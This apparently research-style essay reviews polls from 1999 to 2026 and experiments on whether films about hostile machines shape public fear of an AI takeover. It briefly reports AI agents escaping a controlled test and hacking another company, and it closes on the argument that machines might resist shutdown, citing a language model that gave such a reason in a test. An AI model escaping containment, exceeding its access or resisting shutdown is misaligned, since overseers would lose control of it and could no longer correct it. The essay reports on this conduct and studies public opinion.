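The complete questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *1999 Millennium Survey* (1999) has no question about robots, AI or intelligent machines. It covers topics as varied as asteroids, aliens and married Catholic priests, so the omission suggests that a machine takeover was not a public issue as terrorism was. It doesn't show that people were unafraid, because the survey didn't ask them. Nearly a third of respondents expected an asteroid to hit the Earth, a year after the films *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact*, and a question about robots might have produced a similar number.

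Answers in people's own words are better evidence, because people choose the subject themselves. CBS News' *Poll*, based on interviews with 1,026 adults in December 1999, lists the biggest problems people foresaw for the world in the next century. War came first (18%), followed by hunger (12%), overpopulation (8%) and the environment (6%). For the United States, they named crime, moral values, poverty and health care. Machines aren't among these leading answers, but a few people may have mentioned them, since the leading answers for the world add up to only 44%.

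In the same poll, 70% thought it would be possible in the next century to make robots that look and act like human beings, while only 29% expected contact with aliens. So most Americans thought something like a Terminator or a Cylon could be built. CBS found that 64% thought human cloning was a bad thing, but it did not report whether people thought the same of robots.

### Computers that break and computers that take jobs

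Pollsters asked much more about the Y2K bug than about an AI takeover. Gallup (1999) ran three surveys on it for the National Science Foundation and *USA Today*. The share of Americans who expected major problems fell from 34% in December 1998 to 21% by March 1999 and 11% by late August. Over the same months, the share who had heard a great deal about the bug rose from 39% to 64%. Engineers were repairing systems during this period, so the polls can't separate the effect of the repairs from that of the publicity.

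In August, only 3% of people expected Y2K to cause disasters that could cost lives. Gallup also asked about seven specific failures, and 18% thought that nuclear power or defence systems were likely to fail, compared with 48% for banks. Only cars and trucks had a lower figure. These answers are indirect evidence about fear of an AI takeover, since someone could easily have feared Skynet, the film AI that starts a nuclear war, without fearing Y2K, or the other way round.

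The longest American survey series from the period is about employment. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trend across time*, the National Science Foundation ran eight surveys between 1983 and 2003 that asked whether people agreed that "computers and factory automation will create more jobs than they will eliminate". Someone who disagreed was worried about work and might never have thought about machines taking over.

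Even this series is hard to extend. In 2018 researchers put a similar statement to Americans but replaced "computers and factory automation" with "automation and AI". Agreement was 12 percentage points lower than in 2003, but this does not clearly show growing pessimism, because disagreement was close to its historical level and the share answering "don't know" had risen by 18 points. The new survey was also online, while the old ones were by telephone, and some research suggests that people choose "don't know" more readily on a screen than with an interviewer.

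### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

With so few polls, researchers have turned to newspapers. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. Their method had four steps:

1. They selected every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left just over 8,000.
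2. They paid three people to read each paragraph and rate its relevance to AI and its attitude to AI's future, from pessimistic to optimistic.
3. The same readers marked any specific hopes or concerns, such as better healthcare, lost jobs or loss of control.
4. The researchers grouped the paragraphs by article and year, and adjusted for the number of articles that the newspaper published.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Fast and Horvitz also counted mentions of people losing control of powerful AI systems, giving Skynet as an example. They found only 231 such mentions in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year.

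The true number may be even lower, because a paragraph counted if only one of its three readers marked the concern. When the researchers checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about 81% of the marked paragraphs actually expressed it. If the rule was equally accurate for loss of control, about 187 of the 231 mentions were genuine. Requiring two readers to agree would have removed the wrongly marked paragraphs on military uses, but it would also have missed about two-fifths of the real cases.

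The study also lists subjects that were unusually common in articles about AI. For 2000 to 2004 they include drones, military vehicles, nanotechnology, vacuum cleaners, dolls, virtual reality, longevity and the Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter. Many of these are consumer products or military technology, even though Joy's essay, Hawking's warning, two *Matrix* sequels and *Terminator 3* all date from those years. "Doomsday" appears in the list for 2010 to 2015. The link between AI and science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s.

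Coverage of AI reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz couldn't establish why, but they note that the rise followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. Hopeful and gloomy articles increased together, but the share of coverage about loss of control also grew, and in recent years it was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s.

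Newspaper coverage is an imperfect measure of what the public thinks. Reporters write about events, such as a chess match or a new vacuum cleaner, and a fear that people have held quietly for years isn't news. *New York Times* readers are also not typical Americans. And the search would have missed an article about "thinking computers", however frightening, if it never used the words "robot" or "artificial intelligence".

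Fast and Horvitz also checked their result against ordinary people's writing. They trained a program on the newspaper paragraphs to recognise concern about losing control of AI, then ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on the discussion site Reddit. The concern became more common there too. This supports the recent part of the trend, but Reddit's users may have been reacting to the same news stories, and the posts don't cover the years around 2000.

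### The same question in 1987 and 2015

Polls give a much gloomier picture than the newspaper. In the spring of 2015, Monmouth University asked 1,005 American adults what computers with artificial intelligence would do to society if scientists managed to develop them. A firm called Cambridge Reports had asked the same question in 1987, so the two surveys fall on either side of 2000.

| Effect on society | 1987 | 2015 |
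|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% |
| Equal amounts of both | 29% | 43% |
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% |

In 2015 pessimists outnumbered optimists by almost four to one, even though the *New York Times* was publishing at least twice as many hopeful articles as gloomy ones around that time. Pessimists had also outnumbered optimists in 1987. Hopeful news coverage is therefore poor evidence that the public was hopeful, and the same may well have been true in 2000.

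The share expecting more harm rose by only three points between 1987 and 2015, which is within the margin of error. Those years included *Terminator 2*, the *Matrix* trilogy and Hawking's warnings. Optimism fell by nine points, but most of the growth was in the balanced answer. However, pessimism could have risen around 2000 and fallen again before 2015 without either survey detecting it. The first *Terminator* film came out in 1984, so the 1987 survey also doesn't measure opinion from before the film.

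Monmouth also asked how worried people were that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In all, 44% were worried, 16% very and 28% somewhat. Worry was more common among people who had not gone beyond high school (54%) than among college graduates (28%). It differed little by how much people had heard about recent developments in AI.

Asked about a list of practical uses, 67% of respondents called self-driving delivery trucks a bad idea, and 65% said the same of robot nurses. Fewer, 54%, objected to armed drones that decide for themselves which buildings to attack, although these most resemble Skynet's machines. Respondents may have found delivery trucks easier to picture on their own street.

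### Robots in Europe, and "more powerful than us" in Britain

In the European Commission's 2012 Eurobarometer survey, 70% of people across the European Union had a positive view of robots, although 60% wanted to ban them from caring for children, elderly people and disabled people. Interviewers had first described a robot as a machine that helps people, for example by cleaning or by searching for survivors after a disaster, whereas Monmouth described AI as "computers being able to think for themselves". Because the descriptions were so different, the surveys don't show that Europeans were calmer than Americans, even though they sounded much more relaxed.

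In 2019, Cave and colleagues published a British survey of 1,078 adults that tested the four hopes and four fears Cave and Dihal had found in stories about AI. The fear they called "uprising" was presented as the statement that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. Of the respondents, 44% had come across this idea in the media or in conversation. It concerned 45% and excited 7%, while 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% thought it unlikely.

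More people were concerned about becoming too reliant on machines, and about coming to prefer their company to other people's, than about an uprising. Each of those two fears concerned 51%. Some of the hopes also concerned people. The idea of AI as a perfect friend, for example, concerned 30% and excited only 11%.

That 45% and Monmouth's 44% measure different things. The British statement mentions neither violence nor extinction, and computers could become more powerful than people and still look after them. The surveys also counted responses differently. Monmouth combined "very" and "somewhat" worried, while Cave and colleagues counted anyone who chose one of the three points nearest "concerned" on a ten-point scale.

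Before seeing any of these scenarios, respondents to the British survey chose the statement that best described the role of technology in their lives, and 1% chose "technology scares me". So people who are happy with their phones and rarely worry about computers may still express concern when a researcher describes a future in which computers outrank them.

The survey also asked people to describe AI as they would to a friend, and 622 did. A quarter of them mentioned robots, and almost 8% expressed anxiety instead of explaining AI, sometimes in a single word such as "scary" or "creepy". Only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of these named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because the question contained its title, and two named *The Terminator*. The answers don't show that most people thought first of *The Terminator*, but films may still have influenced them, since they had no particular reason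 to cite one when explaining a technology.

### Extinction in the polls of 2023 to 2026

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, pollsters started asking directly about the end of humanity. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI might cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In a follow-up, at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did.

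The figure then fell to 36% in a smaller YouGov survey at the end of 2024, MarketingProfs reported, and rose again during the following year, according to YouGov (2025). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Both groups had grown up with the same films, so films alone are unlikely to explain why concern rose only among liberals.

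Other 2026 polls asked about extinction differently, and their results range from 27% to 73%. The lowest figure comes from Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, and the highest from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two other surveys fall in between. The research firm Public First carried out one for Politico, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down its results. ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos conducted the other, which The Pulse of NH describes in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

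| Date in 2026 | Reported by | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June | Jain | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely |
| September | The Blaze | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| September | Quinnipiac University | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
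| October | The Pulse of NH | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% said it was high |

Most of this spread probably comes from the wording. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A passenger told that their plane had a one in 100 chance of crashing would be very concerned but would still expect to land safely. People can also agree with the phrase "could potentially threaten" even if they think the threat is unlikely. The three polls about likelihood or risk are much closer together if we count only the Politico respondents who saw a significant risk or near-certainty. Politico's figure is then 37%, and the other two are 33% and 27%. Between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans therefore seem to consider extinction by AI a serious prospect, and a larger group is uneasy about it.

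Headlines tend to use the larger group. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* includes the 26% who saw a moderate risk. The headline is defensible, since someone who sees a moderate risk does believe that AI could end humanity, but the 63% includes both people who are mildly uneasy and people who think the end is almost certain.

Some survey answers are hard to reconcile. According to the headline of an Android Central (2025) article about a YouGov survey for Yahoo, most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is accurate, at least one in ten Americans holds both views. They may be inconsistent, or they may be picturing a disaster that doesn't require superintelligence, such as one caused by an AI in charge of weapons.

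Many people seem to worry more about the misuse of AI or dependence on it than about a robot revolt. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI will act by itself to harm people, and even more worry about human misuse. In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Joy had warned of misuse and Michie of dependence, and neither danger requires machines to revolt.

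Fears about work are at least as common. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which 41% of the British public were afraid of AI and 57% thought it would lead to widespread unemployment. The 41% figure doesn't measure belief in a takeover. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports a Russian poll from November 2026 that asked more directly about control. In it, 59% said fears that AI could escape human control were justified, and 31% said they were exaggerated. Russians over 60 were the most likely to find the fears justified, and those under 30 were the least likely.

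The American polls of September 2026 followed a summer of alarming news. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* mentions OpenAI agents that had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and a researcher who had left Anthropic over the danger of extinction. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll it reports, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. By 2026 people were hearing warnings about AI from the companies that build it, whereas in 1999 they had heard them from films and a few books.

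### Can anyone compare 2000 with 2026?

No poll supports a direct comparison over time. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) also found a lack of good studies that repeat the same questions over the years. Its database holds about 1,800 survey questions, but none from before 2014.

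Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, reported a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, up 11 points in a year. This figure can't be directly compared with Monmouth's 39% in 1987 and 42% in 2015, because the questions were different. Monmouth asked about society as a whole and offered "about equal amounts" as an answer, which 43% chose in 2015. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, and its published results show no middle option. Without that option, many of Monmouth's 43% would have had to choose a side.

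General optimism about the future can't stand in for a measure of fear of AI either. CBS News' *Nearly Two-Thirds of U.S. Upbeat about Future* reports that optimism fell from 81% in 1999 to 64% when pollsters repeated the question a little over a decade later. The drop came years before most people had used a chatbot, so optimism can change a lot for reasons unrelated to AI.

In both periods, people could expect a catastrophe without giving it much weight. Among Americans who thought in 1999 that their country was likely to be involved in a nuclear war, 61% were still optimistic about the nation's future. In 2026, Jain found that only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct left it off that list.

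## Do films about hostile machines make people fear AI?

Many people who work on AI assume that films have shaped public opinion about it. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts told interviewers that popular culture polarises opinion and distracts people from what AI can do today. Since about 2010, other researchers have tested the idea with surveys and experiments. None has shown that films about hostile machines make the general public fear AI, and in two surveys the people who had seen or remembered the most robot films were the most comfortable with robots. But a few results suggest the opposite, and very few of the experiments showed participants a film.

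### Two ways a film could change opinions

According to cultivation theory, long exposure to media gradually moves people's picture of the world towards what the media show. The American communications researcher George Gerbner developed the theory in the 1970s while studying violence on television. Someone who watches crime dramas every night may come to think that violent crime is more common than it is, even if no single programme changes their mind. The theory suggests that years of films about murderous computers would lead viewers to expect such machines in real life.

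That prediction depends on what the films show overall, and science fiction also has many friendly machines, such as C-3PO in *Star Wars*. Even the Terminator is hard to classify, because in the second film a reprogrammed one protects John Connor. Researchers have also disagreed about *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) counts it among the films that portray robots negatively, while *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) cites its robots as an example of a positive portrayal.

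Priming works much faster. Researchers test for it by reminding people of a subject just before asking a question, to see whether the reminder changes the answer. For example, half the people in a survey might answer questions about *The Terminator* before questions about military robots, while the other half answer them in the opposite order. If the first half are more hostile to military robots, the reminder probably caused the difference.

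A priming experiment measures the effect of being reminded of a film, which may be very different from the effect of the film itself. If someone already thinks of Skynet whenever they hear "military robot", a reminder would not change their answer, even if the film had completely changed their opinion.

### "Killer robots" and pictures of Skynet

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and critics accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare people. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. She asked half of them about autonomous weapons in dry military language and the other half about "lethal robots" and "killer robots".

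The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons under either label, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed. With 500 people in each half, the survey could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points, so the label may have a small effect, but it can't explain why most people opposed the weapons.

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young also looked at the influence of films in a second survey, which they published in 2018 and summarised for the politics site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series on a list they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. Neither being reminded of the films first nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

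People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Only among the most devoted viewers was opposition stronger if the film questions came first. This is some evidence that the films themselves had an effect, because taste in films might explain why these viewers were more opposed to begin with, but not why the order of the questions mattered. However, heavy viewers were a small part of the sample, and researchers who check several subgroups are more likely to find an effect in one of them by chance.

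Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill, though films may still have influenced some of them. Film and television offer many kinds of armed robot, including sympathetic ones. Carpenter (2013) had earlier suggested, in *beyond robopocalypticism*, that the robot uprising might have become the best-known story because people were already uneasy about machines that kill.

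In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues used pictures instead of questions about films. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of a 2015 *Avengers* film. Others saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, friendly-looking household robots or no picture. Participants also read a statement that AI could solve many of the world's problems, a statement that it "could spell the end of humanity", both or neither. They then rated their support for AI, which the researchers scored from 0 to 4.

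The pictures had no clear effect on their own. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains and read the warning about the end of humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants and read the hopeful text. But these two groups differed in both text and picture, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the film villains. Averaged over all the pictures, scores for the hopeful and gloomy texts differed by 0.18. Bingaman and colleagues called the combined effect of text and picture small, and suggested that many people may not have known how to interpret the pictures by themselves. A viewer who had forgotten Skynet's logo, for example, would have seen only a geometric design.

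### Why might fans of robot films like robots?

Riek and colleagues surveyed 287 people in 2010. They recruited 132 of them at Secret Cinema in London, where people dress up and explore a film set before watching an unannounced film. The film that month was *Blade Runner*, in which a detective hunts artificial humans. The other 155 answered online. Everyone completed a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots and marked which of 12 robot films they had seen.

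People who had seen more of the films had more positive attitudes. The correlation was 0.28, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes. Only three films had a detectable individual link with attitudes, and all three had likeable robots: *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*. *The Terminator*, *2001* and *I, Robot* had no significant link.

One explanation is that seeing robots on screen makes them seem less strange, much as contact between groups of people can reduce prejudice. Another is that people who like technology choose to watch films about it, as Riek and colleagues acknowledged. Suppose that 20% of technology enthusiasts and 50% of everyone else are afraid of robots before seeing any robot films. The enthusiasts then watch dozens of them, which raises the share who are afraid to 30%. A survey would still find that the heaviest viewers were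 the least afraid, even though the films had made them more afraid.

Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, got a similar result from 379 older adults (average age 66). They asked each person to name up to three films featuring a robot. Those who named more films were less anxious about robots. According to Penn State's report, *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, this seemed to hold even when the robots were not friendly helpers. *The Terminator* and *I, Robot* were among the films people remembered most often. People who recalled human-like robots, or robots they felt sorry for, tended to have more positive attitudes.

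The number of films people can name in a survey is a poor measure of how many they have seen. Someone who had watched twenty robot films but remembered only one counted as less exposed than someone who had watched three and remembered them all. According to Penn State, 160 participants remembered one film, 129 remembered two and 90 remembered three. These figures add up to the whole sample, so the survey included nobody who remembered no films and compared people who remembered one with people who remembered two or three.

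Sundar and colleagues wanted to know whether older people would accept robots as helpers at home. Someone may be happy for a robot to fetch a glass of water and still think that a military computer could start a war. Riek and colleagues used a questionnaire that comes a little closer to measuring fear of a takeover, because one of its three parts covers robots' influence on society, but they reported only the total score.

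### Evidence that science fiction goes with fear

Surveys that asked about machines acting on their own have produced less comforting results. *Why Do We Fear The Robopocalypse?* (2024) cites Liang and Lee's 2017 finding that about one in four Americans was afraid of robots without ever having interacted with one. Liang and Lee measured fear of autonomous robots and AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,541 people. Those with more exposure to science fiction tended to be more afraid. Like Young and Carpenter's heavy viewers, these respondents were answering questions about machines that make their own decisions.

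The difference in wording may explain much of the apparent contradiction. A film fan could reasonably be more relaxed than average about a robot vacuum cleaner and more worried than average about an autonomous weapon. But Liang and Lee's result is also a correlation. Anxious people might be drawn to stories about the things they fear, or people who expect AI to become very powerful might both watch more science fiction and worry more.

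Interviewing the same people twice helps to separate these possibilities. Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 participants in the picture experiment again six months later. People who watched a lot of science fiction in March had not become less supportive of AI by the autumn, compared with people who had started with similar opinions. Those who watched it nearly every day were an estimated 0.06 points more supportive, on the scale from 0 to 4, than those who rarely did. The margin of error allows for a small effect in either direction over those six months, but not a large one.

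Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, predicted support was 2.89 for frequent viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. But among frequent viewers, it was 1.77 for those who regularly talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable to AI, made hostile film machines seem less plausible, while people in conversation dwelt on the frightening ones because they were more dramatic.

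This is a sensible explanation, but the researchers didn't record anybody's conversations. They also warned against overstating these patterns, which together explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in people's opinions. They asked about science fiction in general, so their survey didn't distinguish devoted viewers of *Star Trek* from devoted viewers of the *Terminator* films.

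At the first interview, Brewer and colleagues had asked what came to mind when people thought about AI. Only 35 of the 1,936 people (less than 2%) named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Another 56 answers mentioned machines taking over or the end of the world. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely to describe AI as dangerous. The most common answer by far was "robots", from 554 people. Few of them had probably met a robot that resembled a person, so films may have led them to picture AI as a robot without making them afraid of it.

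People who watch a lot of science fiction can also be more enthusiastic about strange technologies. In an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, those who watched more of it were more in favour of developing ways to upload human minds to computers and to make other planets habitable. Television has often made mind uploading look horrible. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a series about the dark side of technology, a man keeps uploaded minds as prisoners and servants. Such stories may convince regular viewers that an idea is interesting, or those viewers may have liked new technology before they watched any of them, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations.

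### Do viewers believe what they see?

A film is more likely to change someone's expectations of AI if they think it portrays AI realistically. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 to rate the AI in a list of films, series and games. The table gives the results for five of these titles. The answers not shown were "not sure" or, in the last two columns, "a mix of both".

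| Film or series of films | Realistic | Unrealistic | Positive portrayal | Negative portrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I, Robot* | 51% | 29% | 23% | 20% |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | 44% | 35% | 21% | 19% |
| *Wall-E* | 42% | 42% | 46% | 9% |
| *Terminator* films | 35% | 49% | 16% | 35% |
| *The Matrix* | 29% | 51% | 18% | 25% |

People rated the two stories in which machines come closest to destroying or enslaving everyone as the least realistic of the five. Only about a third called the portrayal of AI in the *Terminator* films negative, which suggests that not everyone who saw them learned the same lesson. The realism ratings don't measure how plausible people find a takeover, however. A person could call *The Matrix* unrealistic because its machines use humans as a power source and still think that machines might one day be in charge.

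Nader and colleagues also gave people a list of things AI might be able to do. Just under a fifth (228 people) ticked "take over the world", while 624 ticked "replace human jobs". People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe in a takeover. This finding depends on people knowing where their information comes from, and most of them had more than one source.

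People who thought that entertainment represents AI realistically were slightly more likely to say AI could take over the world (24% of 455) than people who disagreed (19% of 175). Nader and colleagues reported the link as statistically significant, but a five-point gap between groups of this size could easily arise by chance. Their test may also have included the many people who neither agreed nor disagreed.

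Even if the link is real, it doesn't amount to a general fear of AI. Among people with a clear view of AI's future, 83% of those who found the portrayal of AI realistic were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who found it unrealistic. Those who found it realistic were also far more likely to think they could become fond of an AI. People who trust what they see on screen seem readier to believe in both dangerous machines and lovable ones.

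### One film and 56 students

To measure a film's effect on viewers, researchers need to decide at random who sees it. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 29 students to watch the full-length film *Robot and Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief with failing memory who befriends the robot that looks after him. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who investigate a man who claims to have a time machine. This second film is also science fiction set in the near future but has no robots, and the students found both films equally absorbing.

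Students who saw the robot film had a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do, scoring about one point higher on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large when they answered again about 16 days later. But they weren't significantly more willing to use such a robot. The estimated difference in willingness straight after the film was 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the true effect could be a moderate rise or a smaller fall.

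Appel and colleagues argued that the film had an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of care robots felt that the robots fitted better into their own lives, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. However, the study randomised only which film students watched. Students who already liked robots may have been quicker to see what one could do, so their liking could explain both their clearer idea and their willingness. The researchers also recognised that a clearer idea of a technology can put people off it.

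The experiment shows that a single film can leave a lasting impression of what a technology is for. It provides little evidence about fear, because the film's robot is helpful and nobody tries to take over. Appel and colleagues accepted that a story in which technology is the dangerous result of human arrogance might have made people more negative. Nobody can estimate that effect from 56 students who watched either a gentle comedy or a film about time travel.

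### What do headlines about doom do?

News is easier to test than films, because a participant can read a headline in seconds. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read headlines about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none.

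In the first experiment, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The third experiment found a rise of 0.25 on the same scale. It also found a rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but this is proportionally much smaller and was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. So reading about catastrophe makes people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause one, at least for a few minutes. The researchers did not test whether the change lasted.

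The experiments mainly tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, and they found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction. It did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether such stories affect what institutions fund and regulate.

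Other experiments also suggest that the tone of the news matters a little. In Germany, 862 people read a news-style article about AI, and those whose version stressed progress trusted AI more than those whose version stressed risk. A news article presents a danger as real, whereas people watching *Terminator 3* know the danger is invented. But a film lasts two hours and can make an audience care about the people in danger, which five headlines are much less able to do.

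*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. These were an excerpt from Bill Joy's 2000 essay, a more recent warning by Stuart Russell, another by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news story about AI that did not mention extinction. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

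The participants' concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Experts may also be harder to persuade than the public, because they have more reasons ready for the opinions they already hold. One participant objected that a reading predicted the future from a trend in computing, as Kurzweil's books had.

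Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one of the experts named the idea that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Field suggested that cartoonish versions of the danger, such as *The Terminator*, might partly explain why many experts who thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe had never come across the technical arguments for it. If so, the films may have made some people less afraid, by making a serious argument look like science fiction. Field did not test this, and the experts may have been unfamiliar with the arguments for many other reasons, including a lack of time to read them.

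### The missing audiences of 1999 to 2004

In 2004, while *The Day After Tomorrow* was still in cinemas, researchers found that Americans who had seen it were more worried about climate change than those who had not. Nobody seems to have done a similar study for *The Matrix*, *Terminator 3* or *I, Robot*. In 2010, Riek and colleagues asked people about films up to 83 years old, but did not record when or how often participants had seen the films. The other surveys came later, and by 2020 their participants had also used voice assistants and read years of news about AI.

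Comparing viewers with non-viewers would not fully solve the problem, because a famous film also reaches people who have never watched it. People who have not seen *The Terminator* still hear jokes about it, see its posters and read newspaper articles illustrated with its metal skull. If the film had made everyone in a country slightly more nervous about AI, a survey might find no difference between those who had seen it and those who had not.

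An experiment today would face the same difficulty. Appel and colleagues chose two little-known films and still had to exclude six students who had seen or heard of one of them. Applying that rule to *The Terminator* would have excluded almost everyone, and the few adults left would probably not have been typical of the public.

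## What effect did these stories have after the 2000s?

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society for AI researchers, decided to examine fears about the future of its field. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel of 25 researchers, including himself. In its description of the panel's task, AAAI mentioned Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity, Asimov's laws and popular films about "the loss of control of intelligent machines". Films were therefore part of the reason leading researchers looked into the danger, although the panel as a whole ended up sceptical.

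### The Asilomar panel

The panel discussed the subject by email and telephone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers chose the place partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of moving genes between organisms. But the chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), played down the resemblance between the two meetings. The biologists had halted some research because their methods were advancing so fast, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

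The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. They thought popular novels and films had fuelled public concern about intelligent machines, and they were just as doubtful about the utopia Kurzweil promised. One group of panellists suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable, but the interim report hardly explains why they did. Slow progress is a reason to expect a danger later, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

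The panellists still wanted more research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could work out how likely one was. The panel also discussed nearer dangers, such as criminals or hostile governments building malicious software that would learn about its victims over a long period and then act in secret.

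Most people who heard about the meeting learned of it from a newspaper. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) appeared in late July, before the interim report. It opened with scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI who were debating limits on research, and a picture of a robot plugging itself in was captioned "Servant now, master later?" Further down, it reported that the researchers generally discounted the idea of a single, centralised superintelligence and thought they were a long way from building HAL. They were more worried about lost jobs, robots that could kill without a human decision, and criminals who might use synthetic speech to impersonate people.

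The story's facts don't contradict the chairs' report, but its headline and opening fit HAL much better than they fit the panel's concerns. Tom Mitchell, a panellist from Carnegie Mellon University, told the newspaper that the meeting had made him want to speak out more about the vast amounts of personal data that computers were collecting.

Strudelkugel shared the story on Slashdot under the title *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, and readers posted 652 comments. One of the first was a pun on the Terminator and the governorship of California, as Arnold Schwarzenegger, who had played the robot, was then governor. Another reader titled a comment "Scientists watch too many movies." A third doubted that anyone would build many "Skynet-like AIs", because nobody wants a word processor that argues about grammar.

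One reader objected more carefully that film-makers give machines human motives, but a program that people can copy and restart has no reason to fear being switched off. That is a fair criticism of the films, but the argument that machines might resist shutdown doesn't depend on fear. It depends on the fact that a machine can't do anything towards its goal while it is off. Seventeen years later, a language model produced almost exactly that reason in a test.

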